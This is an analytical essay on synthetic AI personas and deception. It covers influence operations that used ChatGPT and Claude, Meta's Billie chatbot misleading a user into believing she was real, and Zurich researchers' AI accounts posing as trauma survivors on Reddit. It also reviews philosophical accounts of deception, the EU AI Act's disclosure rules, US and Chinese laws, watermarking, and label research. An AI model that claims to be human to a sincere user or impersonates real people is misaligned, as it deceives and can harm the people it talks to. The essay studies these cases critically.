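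Exposure on one platform did not end the operation. The name Michael Harrison, one of the seven, had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account in August, but articles under the seven names continued to appear until October. An editor in Florida can't reasonably be expected to follow every company's list of banned accounts, and removing an account leaves online the published articles that make its owner look established.

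### How much the AI contributed

Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators produce writing that legitimate outlets would accept. He thinks this would have been much harder a few years ago. OpenAI considers the campaigns very similar to complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. Both may be right, since fluent English is a small part of the work but a necessary one for an author who claims to be American.

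OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also describes a Russian operation that depended even less on generated text. Its operators set up a bogus research organization called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and they seem to have run it through a fabricated identity. They recruited local people, who apparently had no idea that they were working for Russians and were therefore the people most thoroughly deceived by the false identity. Much of what the center published was these employees' own research.

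The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. In one, they described impersonating a regional education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement had sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, and Polish coverage of it led a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching influence operation it has found. However, it is poor evidence of how effective generated personas are, because AI produced only a minority of the material. The operators also took credit for some events they hadn't caused.

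OpenAI could describe this because the operators used its product. Linvill notes that their attempt to save work helped get them caught. An operation that runs a model on its own computers, as SocialForge does for legitimate reasons, would leave no record with an AI company. The disclosed cases may therefore overrepresent operators who were careless or used the best-known tools.

### Imitating a real person

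An operator can also impersonate a real person instead of inventing one. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that someone had given its model Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator then used the imitations in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, didn't know they were dealing with an AI-assisted impersonation. Mina describes this case alongside the invented journalists but finds no evidence that the same people were responsible for both.

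Pagan and colleagues found that samples of a person's writing can make generated text more humanlike. With 8,400 posts, an imitator may also pick up the activist's opinions, habitual phrases and references to past events, which an acquaintance would use to recognize him.

An editor could have exposed Hoskins by asking to speak to him on the phone. The activist is a real person with a history, so searching for his name would only make the impersonation more convincing. The people it deceived may also have reason to doubt the next message he writes himself.

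## Arguments about when a fictional persona deceives

Whoever imitated the Iranian activist wanted his contacts to believe something false, which is deception in the ordinary sense. Meta's chatbot Big sis Billie is harder to classify, because nothing suggests anyone at Meta wanted Thongbue Wongbandue to think a woman was waiting for him in New York, and a language model may not be able to want anything. Philosophers disagree about how to describe a conversation with an invented character, and their answers affect whether "it was only role-play" is a good excuse.

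### Make-believe

In *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), the philosopher Kendall Walton compared fiction to children's games. A child playing doctor may use a cup as a stethoscope. The cup is a prop, an object that makes certain things true within the game, and the players accept rules about what to imagine. A novel is a more elaborate prop. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Prince Myshkin in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Readers are supposed to imagine that he has epilepsy, and anyone who denies it has misread the book, even though Myshkin never existed.

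People can be moved by things they know never happened. Someone watching a horror film about snakes may feel afraid but doesn't run out of the cinema. Walton calls this feeling a "quasi-emotion" because it comes from imagining a danger, not from believing in one. Other philosophers think it is a genuine emotion, perhaps an irrational one. The dispute makes little difference to the question of deception, since the viewer has no false belief about snakes in either case.

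A prop in make-believe doesn't need an author. Walton imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears, which a passer-by could enjoy as much as a written one. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) applies this idea to text from language models. According to several leading theories of language, words have meaning only if the speaker intends to communicate, follows conventions, or has the right causal connection to the things mentioned. Chatbots seem to meet none of these conditions, yet people understand them and learn from them. To explain this, Mallory proposes that users make believe that a character has spoken.

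The main rival view is that people who treat a chatbot as a speaker are deluded. Its best-known example is the secretary of ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. She had watched him build the program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if she had really believed ELIZA was a speaker, the belief would have affected the rest of her behaviour. She would have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. More probably, she just wanted privacy while typing about personal matters. Mallory concedes that Weizenbaum witnessed the incident.

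Some users describe their attitude this way. Voinea and colleagues quote a woman who had ChatGPT play her boyfriend and who said, "I don't actually believe he's real," though his effects on her life were real. Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* reports a related argument, that make-believe explains why people can be deeply attached to a chatbot and still wipe its memory without qualms. These examples don't show how many users are free of false beliefs.

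Mallory's reasoning about the secretary leads to the opposite conclusion about Wongbandue, who was acting on a belief when he asked for an address and packed a suitcase. Mallory accepts that such cases exist. Someone arguing with a bot on Twitter, for example, would correctly deny playing a game. Fictionalism therefore describes many conversations with chatbots but can't be used to excuse all of them.

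People can also use make-believe to find out about the real world. Walton's example is the remark that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The listener imagines a boot to locate a real town. Mallory thinks people often use chatbots this way. Someone who asks Siri when a film starts pretends that Siri is answering but wants the real time. If the time is wrong, the user misses the film, even if Siri is fictional. Similarly, a player who asks Bridie how to claim for flood damage may want an answer that works outside Pellow Quay.

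### What the role-play account excuses

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model has no authentic voice behind its characters and that "it is role-play all the way down." If a prompt describes a human, a model that says "I'm human" is speaking as that character, much as an actor playing Hamlet claims to be a prince.

"Role Play with Large Language Models" distinguishes three ways a model can produce a falsehood. It can make something up, and regenerating the answer several times will then give very different results. It can repeat outdated or mistaken information from its training, and the answers will then hardly vary. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might name France as champions every time. Or it can play a deceiver, whose answers depend on what each listener already knows.

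Their example of a deceiver is a dishonest car dealer. The dealer has to lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. An investigator who plays both buyers can therefore catch the inconsistency.

These tests would miss the deception if somebody put Bridie on a real network without a label. The flood is in her profile, so she would give everyone the same account of it, as an honestly mistaken person would.

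Shanahan and colleagues developed their account for models without the further training that turns them into assistants, and they are unsure how well it applies after that training. They also don't offer their account as an excuse for harm. If a model tricks a user into sending real money to a real bank account, they write, it is little consolation that the model was only playing a role. At most, their argument shows that the model didn't lie, and someone else may still have deceived the user.

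### Dennett's case against counterfeit people

In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the law should forbid both creating and "passing along" what he called "counterfeit people." According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he thought they would do enormous damage to trust, even if people learned to expose them. He also argued that democracy needs the informed consent of voters, and that counterfeit people could exploit voters' fears until they accepted harmful policies or stopped paying attention. He proposed a watermark that phones and computers would detect, severe penalties for disabling it, and liability for companies whose products others misuse.

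The argument about trust is the strongest because it covers harm to people who were never fooled. After the Zurich experiment, readers of r/ChangeMyView may doubt that a rape survivor who posts there is real. Dennett's prediction that counterfeit people will talk the public into its own subjugation is much more speculative. The seven invented journalists reached established outlets, but their social media comments got few views.

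The proposed ban also seems too broad. Dennett was concerned with artificial people who can pass for real online, and Bridie could do that as soon as someone copied her posts out of the game. A ban on creating any character who could pass for real would cover much harmless fiction. A better rule might treat invented people like stage money, which is acceptable as long as nobody tries to spend it. It would allow them in openly fictional settings and prohibit passing them off as real elsewhere.

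Some commenters at Daily Nous thought that Dennett had undermined his own position. He had long argued that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict its behaviour. They asked what makes a chatbot counterfeit if this works for it too. Another commenter made the good point that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. Bridie's readers are mistaken whether or not language models have beliefs, because they think a woman lost her bakery and could use twenty pounds when no such woman exists.

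The blog Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that Dennett may have had an ulterior motive because, like many educated people, he feared losing a competitive advantage. That fear could explain the essay's alarmed tone, but it doesn't show that his argument is wrong.

### Deception without a deceiver

Traditional definitions of deception require an intention to cause a false belief. Tarsney (2024) points out in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that such definitions work badly for AI. Nobody knows how to establish what a model intends, or whether it intends anything. The people using it may not intend the deception either. A political campaign could have a model write individual messages to voters, and some could be misleading without the staff knowing.

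Tarsney therefore defines deception by its effect. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", meaning that she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think. For a yes-or-no question, the condition is:

|p′ − q| > |p − q|

Here p is the probability she gives to "yes" before the statement, p′ is the probability she gives it afterwards, and q is the probability she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.

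A well-informed person would put the probability that Bridie is a real woman at about 0.01. If a confused user moves from 0.6 to 0.9 when Bridie insists that she is real, the user's distance from the well-informed estimate grows from 0.59 to 0.89, so the statement is deceptive. If a player who knows the game hears the same words and stays at 0.01, they don't deceive the player.

Because the definition applies to one question at a time, an open fiction can deceive people about the world without deceiving them about its characters. The same player might think there is a 30% chance that real councils usually delay flood claims, when full information would lead her to say 20%. If a month of Bridie's complaints raises her estimate to 50%, the posts have deceived her about councils, in Tarsney's sense. *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's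 blog, similarly distinguishes mistaking a system for a friend or therapist from the effect of misleading content.

The definition is deliberately strict and can count both an honest mistake and a true statement that leaves a false impression as deceptive. Tarsney defends this because AI can produce persuasive text on a scale that no human speaker can match. A bigger difficulty is that the result depends on the listener, and a company often doesn't know who is listening. Tarsney acknowledges that measuring a model's effect on many people's beliefs would also take thousands of hours of work. But testing whether users think a particular character is human should take fairly little work, because the correct answer is already known.

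Tarsney would also require AI-generated content to come with the name of the model, the prompt and the full original output. This would expose instructions like the one telling Alex_0 never to mention being an AI. In a game, it would also reveal every secret in Len's profile, so a sensible version for fiction would disclose the instructions about identity but not the plot.

### What "it was only role-play" requires

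A company can reasonably use the excuse that a persona is fictional only if the user knows a game is going on, can leave it, and gets a true answer when she sincerely asks who is speaking.

The first condition follows from Walton's theory. Voinea and colleagues explain that a person takes part in make-believe only if she considers herself subject to its rules, so someone who doesn't know about the game isn't playing.

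Users who know that a persona is fictional can also forget it. Chapter headings in novels and loading screens in video games remind people that they are engaging with fiction, but chatbot windows usually look just like a chat with a friend. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction and think companies probably design it that way because attached users stay longer. They infer this motive from commercial incentives, but a company might also copy a messaging app because people already know how to use one.

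*Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) takes up Simone Natale's idea that people are involved in their own deception, which happens through ordinary conveniences as well as obvious tricks. For example, a player who turns off reminders that the world is fictional because they spoil the mood has made a reasonable choice, but she will have fewer cues to correct her if she later confuses the fiction with reality.

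Being unable to leave a game has more to do with what Tarsney calls manipulation, which is moving someone's choices away from those she would endorse if well informed. It doesn't by itself give anyone a false belief. Unlike a novel, which ends, a chatbot is available all day and may make the user feel guilty for leaving. Voinea and colleagues give the example of a character who says, "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday." The user may know that nobody missed her and still find it harder to stop. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, test the make-believe view against such worries, including that users will become dependent or open to exploitation.

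The third condition protects people for whom the first has failed. It is also the hardest to meet.

### The problem of the sincere question

Suppose a player asks Bridie, an AI-generated baker, "Are you real?" The player may be in character as a suspicious newcomer who thinks Bridie is a ghost, or she may be lonely and half hoping that the answer is yes. Her words are the same in both cases, and the model has no access to what she is imagining.

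Context helps a little in judging whether a user believes a persona is real. Wongbandue's confusion and repeated questions were warning signs, but a user writing a romance might include both. The suitcase he packed was better evidence, but it wasn't mentioned in the chat.

The model doesn't need to be certain, however, because the two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. If s is the probability that the question is sincere, H the harm of misleading a sincere user and B the harm of spoiling a scene, the character should tell the truth whenever:

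s × H > (1 − s) × B

If misleading a sincere user is 99 times as bad as interrupting a story, the character should tell the truth whenever the chance that the user is sincere is above 1%. The 99 is an illustration, but a ratio around that size seems reasonable when the user is planning a journey. A player who gets an unwanted honest answer loses a few seconds and can return to the ghost story.

The simplest policy is for every character to admit to being AI whenever anyone asks. This didn't ruin Ballot and colleagues' experiment, so it wouldn't necessarily ruin a game. But it would be irritating in a story about androids who think they are human, where the question might come up constantly. A player could agree in advance to let the characters lie about being AI, but she might be in a different state of mind six months later, or someone else might be using her phone.

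Another solution is to answer the question outside the story. The app could have a "Who is this?" button, with ordinary software giving the answer instead of Bridie. This removes the ambiguity for anyone who presses it, but the people who most need the answer may not press it because they don't suspect that there is a story.

The software could also add a line below Bridie's reply stating that she is fictional, without restricting what she says. This should suit most players. But Billie's label didn't stop Wongbandue from believing her, so a notice probably won't be enough if the character keeps contradicting it.

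Whether a persona stays in character should probably depend on what could happen if the player believes it. Bridie can tell a player that she's as real as the harbour wall. But if the conversation turns to meeting in person, sending money or stopping medication, she should break character and say that she is an AI, even if nobody has asked. This will interrupt some stories that include such things innocently, but a few interruptions are worth it to stop someone from catching a train to see her.

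Tarsney argues that letting users ask a truthful AI whether it has misled them would not protect everyone. Many people who read political messages and advertisements have no chance to ask, an unwary user may not think of the right question, and a capable system could discourage questions or give answers that are technically true but misleading. Most readers of a social media feed also scroll past without replying, so their only protection is knowing from the start that the characters are fictional.

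### Three personas

Status easily meets the first condition, because a player who has just chosen to be Snow White knows that the dwarfs aren't real people. She can also close the app, although the energy limits and messages from characters give her reasons to return. The third condition matters less on the public feed than in private chats, where a player may start talking about her own life. The excuse therefore covers nearly everything the characters post about themselves, but it wouldn't cover bad advice about a real problem.

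Billie had a label, so Meta could argue that users knew they were in a fiction. The label might have been enough for a user who understood it and wanted to flirt with a fictional woman. But the first and third conditions were not met for Wongbandue, so the argument fails in his case.

The Zurich identities fail the first condition. The posters could stop replying at any time, but they couldn't choose to leave a role-play they didn't know about. A truthful answer to a sincere question would have helped only posters suspicious enough to ask. The researchers could truthfully say that the model was playing a trauma counsellor, but the people reading its comments hadn't agreed to take part in a role-play.

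### Who is answerable

If models have no intentions, it makes little sense to blame them. Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, argues that AI agents are accountable only within a fiction, and that developers and deployers should make clear to users that the agent is a fictional individual. Bridie may owe Len an apology for losing his ovens, but only a person or a company can owe a misled reader anything.

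Voinea and colleagues base responsibility on a duty of care. People are responsible for a harm, even an unintended one, if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce it. A novelist can't change copies already sold or see how readers react. The developer of an online game can monitor players and release updates. An AI company can often do more, because it can watch for dangerous patterns in individual conversations and change a character's behaviour overnight. Although it can't predict every reply, it can foresee that some users will believe a character who claims to be real.

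This argument fits well with Tarsney's definition, under which a statement can be deceptive even if nobody meant it to be. The duty of care then determines who should have prevented the deception. Some of the remedies Voinea and colleagues suggest would be excessive for fiction. They recommend removing humanlike traits such as first-person language, but a fictional baker needs to say "I" to be a believable character. It is easier to defend their view that a company should withdraw a companion chatbot if it keeps causing grave harm despite serious efforts to fix it.

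The company that writes a persona may not be the party that deploys it. Meta did both for Billie, so it alone was responsible for her manner and her presence in Wongbandue's inbox. The Zurich researchers used other companies' models, but they bear most of the blame because they chose the forum and hid the source of the comments. A company whose model will readily pose as a rape victim on a real forum may share some of the blame if it could have foreseen and prevented that use.

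Suppose a Pellow Quay player copies Bridie's post about the forty-one letters to an ordinary social network and asks for donations. The player commits the fraud, because the game's makers presented Bridie honestly. But if the makers learn that this happens every week and still don't mark exported posts as fiction, they become partly responsible.

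## What disclosure rules require and whether labels work

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has required companies to disclose many of the AI characters they offer to the public. It also applies to companies based outside the EU if they sell to people in the EU.

The Act distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. A company that builds its own characters and runs their accounts can be both.

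| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Visibly label deep fakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Visibly label generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

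Only the marking duty had the later date. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a ban on systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent also took effect on 2 December. Labeling the images does not satisfy this ban.

A company that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a studio with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

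The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the details. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In July, the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed the guidelines' formal adoption until the translations were ready. The Commission's web page for the guidelines, last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted.

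### A character in a game

A provider can skip the notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are interacting with an AI. The European Commission wants this exception limited to cases where there is almost no doubt. It isn't enough that people know chatbots exist. If children, elderly people or people with disabilities are likely to use the system, the use of AI has to be obvious to them too.

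In one of the Commission's examples, the AI characters in a single-player video game need no notice if the player clearly can't meet another human there and every user, including vulnerable ones, can tell that the characters are AI. A games lawyer writing for Chambers concludes that the duty to disclose depends partly on who actually plays the game, even if its makers intended it for a different audience.

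This exception arguably applied to Status when each player interacted only with the characters. The case is weaker now that the game has a multiplayer mode, because an account on the feed may belong to a friend. It is also weaker because the players are young and the game is designed to look like a real social network. WishRoll would be safer giving a notice, which would take little effort because the Commission thinks a single prominent one before the first interaction is usually enough.

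Private chats may need more disclosure. The Commission expects periodic reminders where users are vulnerable, in emotional distress or likely to become attached, and it names AI companions specifically. Providers must also make sure that the system discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. The guidelines make no exception for questions asked in character. But providers can choose the form of the disclosure, so a clear line beneath Bridie's reply might satisfy the rule even if she still claims to be real.

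Article 50 has a lighter duty for fiction, but it covers only deep fakes, which are images, audio or video, so it doesn't apply to Bridie's conversation. Her fictional status helps her makers avoid a notice only if it also makes it obvious that she is an AI.

### The same character on a real network

If a company runs Bridie as an automated account on an ordinary social network, the account has to disclose that it is an AI. The European Commission lists AI bots on social media among the systems that need a notice, and it isn't obvious on such a network that a baker's account is automated.

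The notice must be easy to see and understand, and distinct from its surroundings. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough, nor is the word "assistant" or a general statement that a website uses AI. Each person must get the notice by their own first interaction, so an announcement in Bridie's first post wouldn't count for someone who meets her in a reply thread a year later. Under this standard, the small "AI" beneath Big sis Billie's name, with a blue check mark nearby, would at least be open to challenge.

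The duty covers only direct interaction, in which the system itself receives messages and responds. It doesn't apply to a person who has ChatGPT draft a comment and then posts it by hand, or to a customer service agent who uses AI to write better emails. The operators behind the seven invented journalists could probably have posted many of their comments this way. But a company can't avoid the duty just by having a human available to step in. A person must properly review and send the message.

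The Act also excludes systems that scientists develop and put into service solely for research, and the Commission gives the example of a test of whether people can distinguish an AI's speech from a human's. An experiment like the one on r/ChangeMyView might therefore fall outside Article 50. Its participants would have to rely on data protection law and research ethics, which didn't protect the r/ChangeMyView users very well.

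### An invented influencer

The Act defines a deep fake as generated or manipulated content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. On a natural reading, this leaves out an influencer who resembles nobody in particular. The European Commission reads the definition more broadly and includes people who could plausibly exist. This reading fits the purpose of the rule, since an invented customer can mislead a shopper as effectively as a copied celebrity, though a court might find it too broad for the Act's wording.

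On the Commission's reading, a flour company that makes a realistic video of Bridie praising its flour must label the video visibly, not just with a hidden mark for software. The company also can't claim the lighter duty for fiction, because the Commission specifically excludes videos in which a synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product solely to show what it does.

The lighter duty applies to works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, such as a film with a digital replica of a dead actor. The makers must still disclose the deep fake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary labelling rule applies. Bridie's portrait in Pellow Quay could have a discreet notice at the start of the game. It may not even count as a deep fake, because players don't expect the picture to show a real baker.

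A private person who posts a deep fake for fun doesn't have to label it, but someone who regularly earns money from an AI influencer does, because they are acting professionally.

### Where text posts fall outside

A simulated feed is mostly text, and text can't be a deep fake under the Act. Deployers have to label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission counts local politics and public services as matters of public interest, but excludes short texts that don't convey any real knowledge, opinion or fact.

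If Bridie posts on a real network that she misses the smell of her mother's kitchen, the deployer probably doesn't have to label the post. Her complaint about forty-one letters is harder to judge, because it makes a factual claim about how a council treats flood victims. In the game, the same complaint is fiction, and the Commission says the rule doesn't cover AI-generated fantasy novels.

Someone who replies to Bridie must get a notice because they are interacting with her, but someone who only reads her post about the kitchen may have no right to one, even though they are just as wrong about who wrote it. This gap is substantial because most people on a social network read far more posts than they reply to.

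AI-generated text also needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and a named person or company takes editorial responsibility. This rule is sensible for newspapers, but like PeaceVoice's new rules on AI submissions, it would do little to stop an invented columnist.

### New York, California and China

American states have mostly written separate rules for different uses of AI. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) covers AI companions, which the state defines as systems that simulate a human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers similar products. California has also had a law on bots in force since 2019, and New York has required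 advertisers to disclose synthetic performers since June 2026.

China regulates human-like AI services as a separate category. The table gives the terms of the draft rules that its internet regulator published in December 2025. The government then tightened its control of companion apps in 2026, which distressed some users.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, companions | Any AI companion, even if nobody could mistake it for a person | Notice at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues | Up to $15,000 a day |
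| California, companions | A reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, or the operator knows that the user is a minor | Notice that it is AI; for minors, also a reminder at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
| California, bots | Someone uses a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote | Clear disclosure that it is a bot | Up to $2,500 per violation, under the state's unfair competition law |
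| New York, advertising | An advertiser knows that an advertisement contains a generated performer who isn't an identifiable person | Conspicuous disclosure in the advertisement | $1,000 for a first violation, $5,000 for later ones |
| China, human-like services (2025 draft) | A service simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally with the public | Notice that it is AI; pop-up reminders at first use, at a new login and on signs of dependence; a prompt to take a break after two hours | Warnings and orders to correct, then suspension of the service |

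New York's companion rule is the simplest to apply because nobody has to decide whether users are fooled, while California's is harder. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test and suggests that companies disclose even if they think most customers already know they are talking to AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that it isn't always clear which products count as companions.

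California exempts a bot that is part of a video game and can talk only about the game, provided it can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Bridie would qualify if she could talk only about ovens and ferries in the game. If she can also discuss a player's troubles at school, she is legally much closer to a companion chatbot.

The two states also differ in who can enforce the rules. In New York, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703* gives that job to the attorney general. In California, an injured user can sue without waiting for a public office to act, but must first find out about the violation.

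The bot law has the widest gap because it covers only selling and voting. The Zurich accounts tried to change strangers' opinions without doing either, so the law would not cover them. Nor would it cover an account that persuades people to hate their neighbours, as long as the account didn't mention an election. New York's advertising rule does cover the flour video, but the penalty is at most $5,000 per violation, which a large brand could treat as part of the campaign's cost.

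The three-hour reminders would reach few of the people described here, and any effect would be limited to the heaviest users. The average Status player spends 96 minutes a day in the game, which is normally too little to trigger a reminder. Thongbue Wongbandue's entire conversation with Billie was about a thousand words long.

### Marks that only software can read

The EU's marking duty is meant to help identify AI-generated posts after they leave the place where they were made. If a player copies Bridie's letter post to another network, the copy loses the badge on her profile but could keep a mark embedded in the text. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text under the new rules.

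Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a watermarking method in 2023 that uses a secret rule to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, "green" and "red", at each step. The software then nudges the model towards green tokens, which readers don't notice. A detector with access to the rule counts the green tokens and checks whether they exceed the share expected in text without the watermark, which is about half.

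Bridie's post about the forty-one letters is roughly 30 tokens long. Suppose 21 of them, or 70%, are green. An unmarked post of that length would have at least 21 green tokens by chance about 2% of the time. On a network with a million human posts a day, a detector with this threshold would wrongly flag about 21,000 of them. If 25 of Bridie's posts had the same share of green tokens, the probability of that happening by chance would be practically zero. This kind of watermark is therefore much better at identifying an account than a single post, and rewording the posts would weaken it further.

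Even a perfect mark is invisible to someone who doesn't check for it. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency," in which a provider can comply fully while a friend who receives the image in a group chat learns nothing. The European Commission requires providers to make detection tools available, but Hoskins's editors weren't suspicious, and a person has to be suspicious before using one.

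### How often platforms miss the label

Platforms are the obvious candidates to turn hidden marks into visible labels, but Article 50 doesn't require them to. A network that only carries other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the European Commission can only "strongly encourage" it to preserve the marks and show them to users. The largest platforms have separate duties under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, to reduce risks such as disinformation, and labelling is one way to do so. Since September 2025, China has required platforms to check uploads for hidden marks and add visible labels. Its labelling rules cover text as well as images.

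Voluntary labelling had a poor record before the EU's rules applied. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms. The file included standard provenance data, which records how a video was made. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it did so in the description. That same month, the newsletter Indicator tested 516 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms and found that only about 30% were labelled correctly.

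These tests used images and videos, for which the industry has a shared standard. Text-only posts are likely to be labeled less reliably. The tests are also more than a year old, and the duties that began in August and December may have improved labeling since then.

When a platform labels only some generated pictures, people may take the unlabelled ones to be real. Suppose that half the pictures on a feed are generated, and that the platform labels 30% of those and none of the real ones. Of every 100 pictures, 15 have a label, and 35 of the other 85 (41%) are generated. A missing label therefore reduces the chance that a picture is generated only from 50% to 41%, but a user who has seen a few labels and trusts the system might take it as much stronger evidence that the picture is real.

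### Whether a label changes what people believe

Labels often have little effect on persuasion, even when people see and believe them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect. Of the people who got a label, 94.6% believed it, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

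Labels reduce trust a little. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, and were less willing to share them. Labelling a headline as false had about three times the effect. The AI label lowered trust equally for true and false headlines, so it did not help people tell them apart.

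The two experiments on conspiracy beliefs also had mixed results. Only Ballot and colleagues found that an AI label made the debate less effective, and perhaps only slightly.

These results don't show that labelling Bridie's post is pointless. The quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, so there is no particular reason for a label to change its effect. Bridie's post, however, is testimony. It gives readers a reason to be angry with the council only if the woman, the bakery and the flood were real, and readers who understand the label know that none of them were. None of these experiments tested a label on a claimed personal experience, which is the case that matters most for synthetic personas.

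A label can also be useful even if it changes nobody's mind, because it lets people decide whether to spend time arguing with software. Many of the r/ChangeMyView users would probably have declined. Kovalchuk (2026) seems right to argue, in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, that the EU's rules can improve transparency and accountability but can't by themselves deal with foreign interference and political division.

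### Whether reminders help or harm

The argument for repeated reminders is that people forget they are talking to an AI. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argued that a single notice isn't enough and that chatbots should frequently remind users during sensitive conversations that they are talking to an AI with clear limits. New York's rule and the EU guidelines reflect a similar idea.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that the policy of reminding people they are talking to a chatbot rests on a mistaken view of why people become attached (described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know what they are talking to and become strongly attached anyway. The two researchers had previously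 worked together on *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022), a study of harms from emotional dependence on Replika.

They also argue that reminders could make things worse. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding in someone tends to increase closeness, so a reminder might strengthen the attachment it was supposed to loosen. It might also encourage people to reveal more, and WUWM (2026) reports their concern that such disclosures lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer. The bidding for Character.AI's chat records makes this a practical concern.

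For an isolated person, the reminder may hurt. Some users get comfort from a companion and are sad that it isn't human, and a timed notice can bring this up at any moment. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the most extreme case, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They point to a young person who died by suicide and whose last message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its own reality. That is a reason to write and time reminders carefully, but we can't tell from one message whether a reminder would have made any difference, for better or worse.

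The paper bases its argument on related research and doesn't test any reminders. Its best evidence shows that knowing a companion is artificial doesn't prevent attachment. Reminders could still have an effect, just as a well-timed warning may matter to smokers who already know that smoking is dangerous. The claim that reminders cause harm is more speculative than the claim that they have no effect. Supporters of three-hour reminders are asking for a law, but they don't seem to have better evidence.

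The two camps disagree most sharply about timing. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where the risk of unhealthy attachment is greatest. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt in those conversations and would be safer in lighter ones. An experiment could settle this by randomly varying when companion users get reminders and then measuring their loneliness, distress and hours of use over some months. The researchers would need a way to stop the experiment quickly if participants got worse.

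The wording probably matters too. New York requires only a statement that the user isn't communicating with a human. A North Carolina bill described by Tech Policy Press would have companions explain that they are statistical models and don't experience love or lust. That is more informative, but also considerably harsher for a lonely user. California's reminder for minors includes a suggestion to take a break, which might reduce late-night use even if the statement about not being human has no effect.

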